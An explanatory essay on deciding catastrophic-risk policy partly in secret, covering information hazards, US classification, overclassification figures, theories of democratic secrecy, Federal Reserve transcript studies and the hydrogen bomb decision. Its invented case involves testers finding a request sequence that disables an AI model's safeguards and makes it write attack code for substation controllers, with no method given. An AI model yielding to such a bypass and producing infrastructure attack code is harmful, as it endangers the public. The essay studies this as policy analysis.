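# Deciding catastrophic-risk policy partly in secret: trust, oversight and accountability

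## What has to be secret in a debate on catastrophic risk, and what does not?

Catastrophic-risk policy means rules meant to prevent harm on the scale of a pandemic, a nuclear attack or a disabling cyberattack. It includes limits on dangerous biological research and on powerful AI models. Officials often base these rules on technical details that would help an attacker if published. Citizens and the firms that must comply then have to judge a decision without seeing all the evidence for it.

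In an invented case, an AI company plans to release a new model in March. Government testers find that a certain sequence of requests switches off the model's safeguards, and that the model then writes working attack code for the controllers in a common make of electricity substation. An informant inside a criminal group has told an intelligence agency that the group is looking for this kind of tool. The government orders the company to hold the model back for 90 days and announces only "a serious security concern". Officials say they cannot add anything, because utilities need months to repair the controllers and describing the flaw would give attackers most of what they need. Customers and rival firms cannot tell whether the testers found something grave or minor. The real US arrangement is looser on paper. A June 2026 order asks developers to share certain new models voluntarily with the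 government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

The substation flaw is an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines this as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It can also be a bare idea, since a capable team may need to learn only that something is possible. Pointing out one good method also helps attackers, even if it is already in print, because they would otherwise have to search through a vast number of possible methods. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. A document with the data deleted can still reveal the idea or draw attention to the method.

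Governments control hazards of this sort mainly by classification, a formal restriction to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The US rules are set out in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still governed the system in August 2025, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification. An authorized official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe that damage. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, correspond to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage. A reader needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible for access) and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The reader's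 official work must also require that particular item, which is what "need to know" means, so a clearance alone gives access to very little.

The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The testers' findings can be classified because the list of eligible subjects includes vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. What the company's engineers learn on their own about their model does not become classified merely because it is dangerous.

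### Four reasons for keeping something back

"Security" in the invented case covers four separate reasons for silence, and they protect different things for different lengths of time.

Protecting the public justifies withholding the sequence of requests and the weakness in the controllers, but only until the utilities have made their repairs. US rules can accommodate this, because an official who classifies something must set a date or an event for its release. The default is 10 years and the normal maximum is 25. Some dangerous methods, however, can't be countered by a repair. A technique for making a pathogen more transmissible may stay dangerous for decades, and the rules allow agencies to keep the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction secret even past 50 years.

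The need to protect the informant justifies withholding the name and any fact that only a few members of the criminal group could have known, but it doesn't justify withholding the flaw itself. The flaw could be public by summer, but the name may have to stay secret for decades because the informant may face reprisals for life. The order also exempts human sources from its 50-year limit.

The company has commercial reasons to protect the design of its safeguards, its training methods, and the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned). Bostrom lists the loss of such assets to a rival as a separate information hazard. This is a reason to keep the information from competitors, though hardly from a government reviewer, and it applies only while the commercial advantage lasts. It is also not a ground for classification, because the Obama administration's order forbids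 officials to classify information to restrain competition or to spare an organization embarrassment. The company therefore has to rely on trade-secret law and on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the US public-records law.

Finally, officials want to argue freely. Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, accepts that closed discussion lets people try out unpopular arguments and change their minds without losing face. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 closed their debates partly for this reason. But Donohue argues that this justification weakens as a decision approaches. The reasoning behind an adopted rule helps determine what the rule means, so hiding it comes close to hiding the law. If one adviser opposed any delay and another wanted a year, the need for frank discussion is therefore a reason to conceal who said what, but not to conceal the 90-day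 order or its grounds.

Officials who put all of this into one file under one marking lose these differences, and US rules make the loss worse. A document that draws on several classified sources must stay secret for the longest period that applies to any of them, so a memo that mixes the flaw with the informant's report stays secret as long as the informant's report does. Release also runs late in practice. Goitein (2023), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified to the US Senate that the "automatic" release of records at 25 years is far from automatic, because several agencies first conduct long reviews. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 wanted its interviews with the President and other senior officials released, but they were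 still classified more than twenty years later.

### Five layers

A government can decide separately whether to hide each of the five layers of a partly secret process: its existence, its rules, its participants, its outcomes and reasons, and its technical detail. The invented case divides among these layers as follows.

| Layer | Item | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The government tests models and can delay them | Almost nothing |
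| Rules | The legal power, its time limit, the standard of danger | Little, though exact test questions would help a developer train a model to pass |
| Participants | The agency and the company | Little |
| Participants | Individual testers | People to bribe, threaten or deceive |
| Participants | The informant | A person to silence |
| Outcomes and reasons | The 90-day delay | A hint that this model, and perhaps its predecessors, can do something valuable |
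| Outcomes and reasons | "It helps people attack infrastructure" | A somewhat narrower search |
| Outcomes and reasons | "It helps people attack substation controllers" | A much narrower search, possibly enough for an expert |
| Outcomes and reasons | The advisers' disagreement | Nothing of technical use |
| Technical detail | The sequence of requests | The attack itself, for anyone who can reach a copy of the model |
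| Technical detail | The weakness in the controllers | An attack that works without the model |
| Technical detail | The model's weights | A copy to run with no safeguards at all |

Publishing the existence of the testing and its legal basis does very little harm, and a binding rule hidden from the people it governs would be secret law. It is harder to decide how much detail to give about the reasons for the delay. More detail helps citizens judge the delay, but it also helps attackers work out where to look. No general formula determines how specific to be, from "infrastructure" down to "substation controllers".

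The Obama administration's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. An attacker who knows the date of the delay, and then sees utilities all replacing one make of controller, has learned most of what the government withheld. This risk is the best argument against treating the layers as fully separate, but an agency could use it to justify withholding nearly anything. The order also requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to move the secret part into an addendum if it is small.

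### Shallow and deep secrecy

In the invented case, everyone knows that the government is holding something back. Suppose instead that an official telephones the company, and the company announces a delay "for quality reasons". The hidden facts are the same, but nobody outside knows there is anything to ask about. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow when ordinary citizens understand that the government is denying them information and can estimate to some extent what it is. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials conceals that it exists, so that outsiders cannot learn of it, check it or influence its use. Most state secrets fall between the two, and Pozen uses four variables to determine where.

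The depth of a secret depends first on how many people know it, since each additional person could leak it or work out the rest. It also depends on who those people are. In Pozen's example, the Central Intelligence Agency plots to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, they all have similar training and habits of silence. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers may change the outcome, because their job is to enforce the law and assassination is illegal. By the same logic, briefing one opposition legislator would make the secret of the AI delay shallower than briefing fifty more testers would.

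How much outsiders know is harder to measure. Citizens can learn from published rules that a certain kind of secret exists and how to challenge it, but this helps only as far as they could have guessed what the rules would cover. Americans knew during the Second World War that their government kept military secrets, but Pozen argues that this gave them no effective notice of radiation experiments on human subjects. Likewise, if a published rule let the government delay AI models for security reasons, nobody would learn from it that an agency meant to use the substation flaw in its own hacking.

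The last variable is when people learn the secret. If news of the assassination plot comes out the day after the killing, it is too late to affect the killing, and Pozen would still count the plot as a deep secret. People who learn the reason for the AI delay on day 30 can contest the other 60 days, whereas a year later they can only blame or excuse the officials.

Pozen finds deep secrets much harder to defend than shallow ones, but attention hazards provide an argument for them. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it infers that the hidden idea is valuable. US agencies may already refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified. The argument looks weak for the AI model, because the company has advertised a March release. People will notice when it does not come, and a false explanation would last only until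 the first leak. The argument is stronger when nobody expects an announcement, such as when a laboratory stumbles on a dangerous technique that no one else is looking for.

Some parties also know more of a secret than others. Officials see the whole file. A cleared reviewer, someone outside the deciding agency who may read the secret material and report on it, sees whatever the agency's terms of access allow. Legislators, who can change the law, may get a briefing that they cannot repeat. The affected firm, or in biology the affected scientists, may understand the technical detail better than the government does but know nothing about an informant. Civil-liberties groups usually work from public information and past cases. The public sees least, though both an attack and a needless delay would harm it.

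### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

Outsiders have a reason to doubt officials who say they cannot explain a decision, because officials sometimes overclassify. To overclassify is to restrict information whose release would do no serious harm, and Goitein also counts classifying information at too high a level or keeping it secret for too long. Official complaints go back to 1956, when a Defense Department committee warned that overclassification had reached "serious proportions". Some examples are comic, such as a Navy study of shark attacks that stayed classified until 1958. Others are abuses, as when an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff in 1947 to classify any documents about radiation experiments on people that might upset public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

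The estimates of its extent are high and scattered. A Defense Department task force judged in 1970 that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could fall by perhaps as much as 90 percent, Goitein reports. Blanton (2005), in *Rising Tide of Secrecy*, collected later figures for a House subcommittee:

- Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets (quoted in 1997).
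- Thomas Kean, who chaired the September 11 commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified (July 2004).
- Carol Haave, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the share at "50-50", and William Leonard, then head of the Information Security Oversight Office, at "even beyond 50%" (August 2004).

Christopher Shays, who chaired the August 2004 hearing, said that estimates ranged from 10 to 90 percent (The Washington Times, 2004). The estimates are impressions from experienced readers who had each seen a different part of the system.

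Two figures come from reviews of individual documents. Leonard testified in 2004 that an appeals panel of officials from several agencies overrode the classifying agency, wholly or in part, about 60 percent of the time. That rate is probably higher than it would be for classified documents in general, because people tend to appeal the refusals that look weakest. A better figure comes from a 2006 audit of records that agencies had pulled from the National Archives on classification grounds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* reports that 24 percent of the sampled withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and another 12 percent questionable. If any figure is reliable, it is this one, and it is well below what Kean or McDaniel supposed. But it covers old papers that agencies had singled out for removal, which may not resemble current secrets.

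Better figures on overclassification are unlikely soon. The Pentagon's inspector general found no generally accepted definition of the term, so it checked procedure instead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*. About 70 percent of the documents it checked had faults such as wrong markings, but a wrongly marked document may still deserve to be secret. The last government-wide count, for 2017, recorded 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone carries an existing secret into a new document, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The oversight office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. The incentives to overclassify are clearer. Goitein testified that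 officials face harsh penalties for failing to protect a secret, while nobody has ever suffered serious consequences for classifying too much.

None of these figures can show whether a particular secret, such as the substation flaw, is real, because a system that classifies nine documents in ten needlessly could still be right about the tenth. The nearest evidence on catastrophic-risk information comes from the US Energy Department, which makes nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy System to Undergo “Thoughtful Scrutiny”*, the department's staff spent a year in the mid-1990s reviewing its classification rules and concluded that hundreds of categories of classified information should be public, and the department released most of them. The Defense Department blocked the release of some others, including the places where the United States had once kept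 nuclear weapons.

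## Can a partly secret decision be democratically legitimate?

Even if the officials in the invented case are right that publishing the substation flaw would help attackers, citizens still have to live under a decision whose main evidence they cannot examine. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in his essay "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), and much of the later debate starts from it.

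### Thompson's dilemma

The first premise of Thompson's argument, quoted in *Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska, 2018), is that citizens must at least be able to call officials to account, which requires knowing what officials do and why. The second premise is that some policies a democracy might well choose would work badly, or not at all, if made public. Police can't infiltrate a gang after announcing where they will place their agents, and a government that announces a devaluation early throws the markets into turmoil. The third premise, quoted in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009), is that citizens can't openly weigh such a policy before deciding whether to keep it secret, because doing so reveals it. A democracy therefore seems to have to give up either the policy or accountability for it.

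Thompson places the conflict over secret policy within democracy rather than between democracy and security, because voters may want the secret policy, or would consent to it if they could. Chinen gives the example of the American codebreakers who read Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Publishing the messages would have helped citizens judge the danger from Japan, but the Japanese would then have changed their codes, and both citizens and officials would have known less about how the danger was developing.

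*On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar 2007) discusses two ways to soften the dilemma. The first is for officials to publish the facts once the danger has passed, so that citizens can judge them then. The second is for the public to discuss the general type of decision in advance, test it on hypothetical cases and write guidelines, even if officials cannot disclose the particular decision. Thompson concedes that this general discussion often misses what is controversial about a particular case. For example, few people would object to a rule that lets the government delay an AI model that endangers infrastructure. People would instead argue about whether a specific flaw justifies a 90-day delay, and debating the rule cannot settle that.

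In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Thompson and Amy Gutmann also argued that even a necessary secret is justified only if the public can debate whether the secrecy is necessary and what form it should take.

### Tests of publicity

Immanuel Kant proposed a test in the 1790s that can help separate acceptable secrets from unacceptable ones. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, could not survive publicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a negative test, meaning that an action that fails it is unjust but one that passes is not necessarily just. The test also applies only to the maxim, so officials may be able to pass it while keeping the action itself secret. They could announce the maxim "Delay a dangerous model until the utilities have made their repairs" without defeating their purpose, but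 not "Delay a model to help a rival firm whose owner supports the president."

The weakness of this test is that officials apply it to themselves, in their heads. Sagar imagines backing it up with a lie detector, which could confirm that an official sincerely believed the policy would survive publicity. But officials convinced they are right will believe that of almost anything they do. Sagar cites the philosopher David Luban's remedy, which is to make it more likely that policies will actually become public.

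Jeremy Bentham thought every secret should eventually come out, because the harm from disclosure ends at some point but the public always benefits from being able to judge its officials. He admitted, though, that defence and foreign relations hardly allow a time limit. He hoped that frequent changes of representatives would help, since newcomers have less reason to keep hiding their predecessors' business. Sagar doubts this, because newcomers have their own interests. For example, shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, President George W. Bush signed an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of past presidents. Historians expected Reagan's papers to cover the Iran-Contra affair, in which Bush's father and several members of Bush's own administration had figured.

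Gutmann and Thompson require actual publicity in advance. They let officials hide the details of a policy, but officials must disclose the policy itself and the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards. Thompson later called this second-order publicity, meaning that the public debates the rule for keeping secrets but not the secrets themselves. In the invented case, a legislature would openly debate, without needing to mention substations, whether the government may delay AI models at all, what degree of danger justifies a delay, how long it may last and who checks it.

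A deep secret fails this test. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, because even many of its workers did not know what they were making. A legislature could try to avoid this problem by openly authorizing programs whose existence officials may deny. This would make the secrecy slightly less deep, but citizens would have approved a category without any idea of which programs it included.

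Shallow secrets can also be a problem, because someone has to judge how much the published reasons would give away, and that is normally the agency that wants the secret. Sagar, writing in 2007, gives the example of the US intelligence budget. Officials had refused requests for even the most general figures for half a century. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had told Congress that publishing a single total would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that this debate would soon expose the details. If officials can withhold a total on those grounds, second-order publicity may give the public only reasons too vague to argue with.

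Secret law does more damage, because officials can leave the public rule in place and hide how they interpret it. Suppose a statute allows delays for "serious danger to critical infrastructure", and a confidential legal opinion takes "infrastructure" to include the stock market. Officials are then applying a rule that citizens never debated. Lawyers do stretch texts under pressure. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) points to the Justice Department lawyers who found legal authority for torture during the "war on terror". Second-order publicity therefore has to cover how officials interpret the rule.

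### Who checks the checkers?

Sagar's main objection applies to every scheme in which somebody inspects secrets for the public. Nobody can judge whether officials have good reason to withhold the substation flaw without seeing it. If an official makes that judgment, the evidence comes from the people under suspicion. A committee of legislators or an independent regulator would also work in secret, so citizens could not see whether it did its job. Each new overseer moves the danger of abuse somewhere else, and the public has to trust another insider.

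Sagar argues that a committee's apparent safety over a single official depends on the threat of exposure. In *The Federalist*, Alexander Hamilton reassured readers that at least one legislator would be sharp enough to detect a conspiracy and honest enough to tell the voters. A secret committee cannot let a lone member do this, because any member could then release anything, so it has to decide what to disclose by a rule such as majority vote. A majority from the president's party may then cover up for the president, while an opposition majority may release a justified secret to embarrass the government.

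Sagar argues that even if overseers succeed, citizens cannot tell that they have. Citizens also cannot simply disbelieve every claim that rests on secret evidence, because they allowed their government to keep secrets on the assumption that some information has to stay hidden. Sagar concludes that democracies in practice rely on leaks, but citizens then have the same difficulty judging the leakers.

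Most writers who respond to this problem accept that someone must be trusted and try to choose that person better. In *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, Stirnimann asks that at least one person outside the body concealing the information also see it. Mokrosinska suggests putting opposition members on oversight committees, as Germany does, where the majority and minority parties take turns as chair. Where party interest still gets in the way, a panel of independent experts could take over. She also borrows the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser's idea of review in stages, in which a small group sees the material first and can vote to pass it to another group. Members of the first group know that others may examine their work, which restores some of the exposure that Hamilton relied on.

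Independence among reviewers could make an abuse less likely to get past all of them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of three reviewers would go along with an abuse 30 percent of the time. If they decide independently, all three go along in 2.7 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all follow the same party leader, all three go along in 30 percent. The gain also depends on a single reviewer being able to dissent publicly without giving the details. A partisan could misuse that right, so a dissent would justify closer scrutiny but would not prove an abuse.

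Sagar can answer that citizens do not know the 30 percent figure or whether the reviewers are independent. But much of the relevant evidence is outside the secret file. Citizens can find out who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, whether they have ever objected to anything, and whether their past judgments proved sound once the documents became public. This weakens Sagar's claim that citizens have no good reason to trust an overseer whose material they cannot read. People judge doctors and accountants on similar evidence, although bad results usually show up sooner in those cases.

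It also helps when secret claims can be checked later. Once the utilities have repaired their controllers, anyone can check whether the flaw was as serious as the officials and reviewers said, and people who expect that check have a reason to be careful. Sagar's objection is strongest for the informant's report or a dangerous biological method, where that check may come very late or never.

### Can a secret act carry democratic authority?

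Thompson treats the public's ignorance as a defect that second-order publicity partly repairs. Mokrosinska denies that it is a defect, at least where authority is concerned. She starts from an old idea about commands, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart named content-independence. On this view, a legitimate authority's order binds people because of who issued it and how, whatever it tells them to do. For example, a citizen who thinks a tax law is foolish still has to pay the tax. Mokrosinska builds on this idea in four steps.

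1. Democratic decisions bind citizens because they come out of democratic procedures, even when citizens think them mistaken.
2. What citizens authorize is therefore the power to decide, within certain limits, and not the content of each decision.
3. If the content does not matter to the authorization, citizens do not need to know it.
4. It then makes no difference whether they are ignorant of it because they never looked or because the state has hidden it.

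Some of the limits concern substance, such as respect for justice, equality and privacy. Others concern procedure. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Mokrosinska writes that citizens need to know and authorize the rules under which officials make policy, including the areas in which officials may keep secrets. Officials must also be held to account, and for this she returns to Thompson's second-order publicity, along with oversight committees and later disclosure.

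She extends democratic authority only to shallow secrets, for two reasons. Classifying information is an order to citizens not to seek or spread it, and they cannot obey an order that officials have never communicated. Citizens also cannot demand an account of a program they have never heard of. In her 2022 article, she applies these limits to Poland, which refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on its territory between 2002 and 2004. The program fails the procedural limit because it was a deep secret, and the substantive one because the secrecy covered human rights violations.

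The move from the second step to the third can be challenged. Citizens who obey a law they think mistaken can still read it, criticize it and campaign to repeal it. Content-independence explains why they should obey in the meantime, but it doesn't show that they can do without the knowledge they need to change the law. Mokrosinska could reply that changing the law belongs to accountability, which she treats separately. Her account would then depend heavily on oversight, because a secret decision has authority only if it stays within the substantive limits, and somebody has to read it to find out whether it does. This raises Sagar's question again of why the public should believe whoever reads it. Mokrosinska takes the question seriously, but she answers it only with proposals for better committees and says that a full response would need a separate study.

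### Must law always be public?

The philosopher Christopher Kutz takes nearly the opposite view in "Secret Law and the Value of Publicity" (2009), which Mokrosinska quotes at length. Kutz argues that secrecy undermines a government's right to rule, because citizens who don't know what the state does cannot tell whether they agree with it, and so can neither consent nor object. He also argues that the purpose of law is to coordinate people by directing their actions, which a directive cannot do if nobody has heard of it.

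The argument from coordination applies to fewer laws than it seems to. Lon Fuller pointed out that most modern laws concern particular trades, and that it hardly matters if the average citizen has never heard of them. Hart accepted that some laws guide only officials. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought laws could be secret as long as somebody knows them some of the time. Mokrosinska concludes that a directive telling spies how to collect foreign intelligence can work well without the public knowing about it.

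An order to delay an AI model is different because the company has to obey it and other developers have to know the standard to plan their own releases. A secret standard would therefore fail even on the narrow view of what law is for. The hard cases are rules that instruct only officials but determine what happens to everyone else, such as a directive on whose messages an agency may read. The agency's staff know the directive and can follow it, so it coordinates them well enough. But Kutz's argument from consent still applies, because the people whose messages the agency reads cannot object to a rule they have never seen. Kutz seems to have the better case on rules of this kind. Mokrosinska's own account partly supports him, since she requires citizens to know the rules that limit secret power.

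### Is necessity enough?

Officials usually defend a secret by saying that they had no choice, rather than by appealing to content-independence. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the Manhattan Project this way, arguing that self-preservation is a democracy's most basic task. Such arguments are easy to make in catastrophic-risk policy because the harm to be avoided is always enormous.

Mokrosinska denies that necessity makes secrecy legitimate, both in her 2022 article and in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Defenders of necessity usually need a threshold of danger, below which citizens have a right to accountability and above which security takes priority. She argues that a threat nobody foresaw when setting the threshold will eventually arrive. Officials will then reconsider the threshold and may lower it, and the next threat will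 give them a reason to lower it again. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes the same point about emergency laws. However carefully legislators list the emergencies that justify suspending the law, a government can claim that a new one is pressing enough to justify suspending the list.

She gives examples of this. After the attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris in 2015, the French government used its emergency powers against climate activists who planned to protest at a UN summit two weeks later. The British government used a veto reserved for "exceptional circumstances" to withhold the minutes of Cabinet meetings about invading Iraq. The Information Commissioner, who regulates access to official records in Britain, observed that the most important minutes would always count as exceptional.

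Mokrosinska does not rule out governments acting from necessity. She borrows the political theorist David Owen's distinction between justifying an act, which officials do with reasons they can give in advance, and vindicating it, which means that the act broke a principle but the community, all things considered, has no reason to regret it. Deep secrecy might be vindicated, but it would still be outside the government's authority. Her 2026 essay leaves open whether this verdict would come from courts that excuse the officials afterwards or from some form of public judgment.

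The argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove its conclusion. Law already allows some exceptions for necessity, such as force in self-defence, and assault is still banned. A government can always claim that a new danger overrides the rules, but courts and legislatures can reject the claim. Mokrosinska answers that judges tend to defer to the executive in a crisis, but this is institutional behaviour that could change. Vindication is also a problem, because people can't decide not to regret something until they have found out about it.

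Her position implies that officials in the invented case may delay the model because they think it necessary, but only if a public rule gives them the power to do so, since "a serious security concern" is not enough by itself.

### Where they agree and where they part

Thompson, Gutmann and Mokrosinska would probably accept the 90-day delay on similar terms. The government would have to admit that it was withholding something, act under a rule that the public could read and debate, and release the details once the utilities had finished their repairs. Mokrosinska would also require a committee with opposition members to examine the file in the meantime. Kutz's argument applies most strongly to the rule, including any official interpretation of it.

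Sagar accepts that some secrets are legitimate, but he objects that the public cannot tell from any of these terms whether the people who read the file are honest. He thinks only access to the secret material could give citizens a sound reason for trust, whereas Mokrosinska relies on the design of the committee.

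## Does closed deliberation reason better or worse?

Even trustworthy officials can reason badly. Defenders of closed deliberation think officials reason better in private, where they can admit doubts and change their minds. Critics think privacy excludes the people who would have caught mistakes, so an error shared by everyone in the room goes unchallenged. In the invented case, the advisers who settle on a 90-day delay may be arguing more frankly than they could in public, or they may be missing information that outsiders would have given them.

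In "Behind Closed Doors" (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers argues that publicity can both improve and damage reasoning. Having to answer critics makes people examine their reasons and drop the bad ones, which she calls the Socratic effect. Having to address a wide public makes them look for reasons that others could accept, which she calls the democratic effect. For example, a senator can't publicly justify a dam by saying that a cousin owns the building firm. Secrecy, in her account, mainly threatens the democratic effect, because people in the room can bargain over their own interests. An audience can damage the Socratic effect, because speakers start to flatter their listeners, protect their image and refuse to concede a point. Chambers calls the result plebiscitary reason, meaning shallow appeals addressed to everyone.

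The Constitutional Convention of 1787 gives some support to both sides. Donohue reports that James Madison later said no constitution would have been adopted if the debates had been public. Thomas Jefferson called the secrecy an "abominable" precedent. The delegates' formal task was only to amend the Articles of Confederation, but they designed a new government behind closed doors. Donohue lists this kind of overreach among the disadvantages of secrecy, along with the loss of outside expertise and the extra power it gives participants.

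### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The US Federal Reserve accidentally provided a rare chance to compare how the same people argue with and without an audience. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, consists of seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later new ones too, with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

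Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this fear on meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate and then ask the others for their views, so the researchers could record who spoke against the proposal. Members spoke against it less often after 1993, even after the researchers adjusted for economic conditions and forecasts. Their formal votes did not change, which Meade and Stasavage expected if publication was the cause, because the Fed had published the votes all along. Spoken disagreement matters here because most of it does not appear in the votes. Meade (2005) found disagreement of around 30 percent in discussions of the short-term interest rate, against an official dissent rate of 7.5 percent.

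Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied the same change over the same years but viewed publication more favourably. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke and separated two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members present views prepared over several weeks. In the policy discussion, they react to the chairman's proposal. The average member's contribution changed as follows.

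| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −15.7% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members were giving longer, more scripted speeches with more data and questioning each other less. These averages are not fully reliable, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. The economy was also changing, so Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to win or lose. The percentages here compare a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, and are shares of the average before 1993. In the economic discussion, newcomers increased their use of numbers by 48 percent relative to veterans and covered a wider range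 of topics. In the policy discussion, they cut their questions by 52 percent and their statements by 34 percent relative to veterans, kept to fewer topics, and became slightly less likely to dissent. Almost none of these differences appeared when the researchers reran the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990.

So publication seems to have made newcomers both better prepared and more timid. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up the topics that newcomers had raised. By this measure, newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 1.6 to 12.4 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity, but add that this alone does not show that monetary policy improved. A topic can also spread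 through a committee without improving its decisions.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Meade and Stasavage measured only whether people openly disagreed with the chairman, so their results could not show a gain in preparation. Hansen and colleagues also looked at what members brought to the meeting, which publication seems to have improved. Both studies found signs of conformity once the chairman had made a proposal.

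In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, Gardner and Woolley (2017) doubt that publication had much lasting effect either way. They counted sentences containing words associated with reasoning, such as terms for evidence and inference, in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share was 14.3 percent before the change and 18.6 percent after it, but the rise had started with Greenspan's appointment in 1987. Once they controlled for the chairman and economic conditions, publication made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the newcomer comparison, because a member reading from a script can use many reasoning words without listening to anyone.

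Another possibility is that the real argument moved to unrecorded conversations before the meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, argue that experts who want to look competent will settle their differences in such conversations and then present a united front in the recorded meeting. According to the former governor Laurence Meyer, Greenspan visited the governors one by one in the week before a meeting. But when Hansen and colleagues excluded the governors, who could most easily talk to the chairman informally, from their analysis, their main results became stronger.

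Swank and colleagues also show why committee members may still worry about their reputations when they deliberate in secret. If a committee known to be reluctant to change course does so anyway, outsiders infer that all its members saw strong evidence, and they think more highly of the members. Members then have a reason to back the change even when one of them has seen evidence against it, since nobody outside will learn of the doubt. A secret committee can therefore favour bold decisions because they make it look confident.

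In the most recent study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) examined 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Disagreement with the chair fell after 1993, by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among regional presidents. They also estimated how often members recommended the right policy, meaning a tighter one in a boom and a looser one in a recession. Members did so more often under secrecy in booms, but more often under publicity in recessions and overall. They suggest this is because members who expect to be read suppress their leanings towards high or low rates to look like impartial experts. If so, some of the lost disagreement was bias that the committee could do without. The result depends heavily on the model, because they inferred booms and recessions from forecasts and the members'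 own recommendations rather than from what later happened to the economy.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Fed hid its debates, but most of the economic data were public. When President Truman decided whether to build a hydrogen bomb, the government hid both the debate and the facts behind it.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In response, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for the "Super", a fusion bomb that could be hundreds of times as powerful as existing weapons. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eight of them met at the end of October and unanimously advised against an all-out effort to develop it.

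They gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. Their main objection was that a weapon with no upper limit on its power would be useful chiefly for killing civilians. They also thought that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack, and that making tritium for the hydrogen bomb would reduce the production of plutonium for atomic bombs. Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to propose a mutual pledge to the Soviet Union first, and pointed out that a test that broke the pledge would be detectable.

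The committee also recommended declassifying enough for a public policy statement. The government could name deuterium as the main fuel and describe the scale of the destruction without revealing how to ignite the fuel or the role of tritium. This would have separated the reasons for the decision from the dangerous technical detail, but the government did not follow the advice.

The commissioners split three to two against the bomb, while the military chiefs and the leaders of Congress's atomic energy committee wanted it. Truman referred the question to the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The public learned of the question only because Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned a superbomb on television in November. On January 31, 1950, Truman met the three officials for about seven minutes, asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, heard that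 they could, and announced that work would go ahead. Citizens did not know that the government's scientific advisers had unanimously opposed a crash program, or why.

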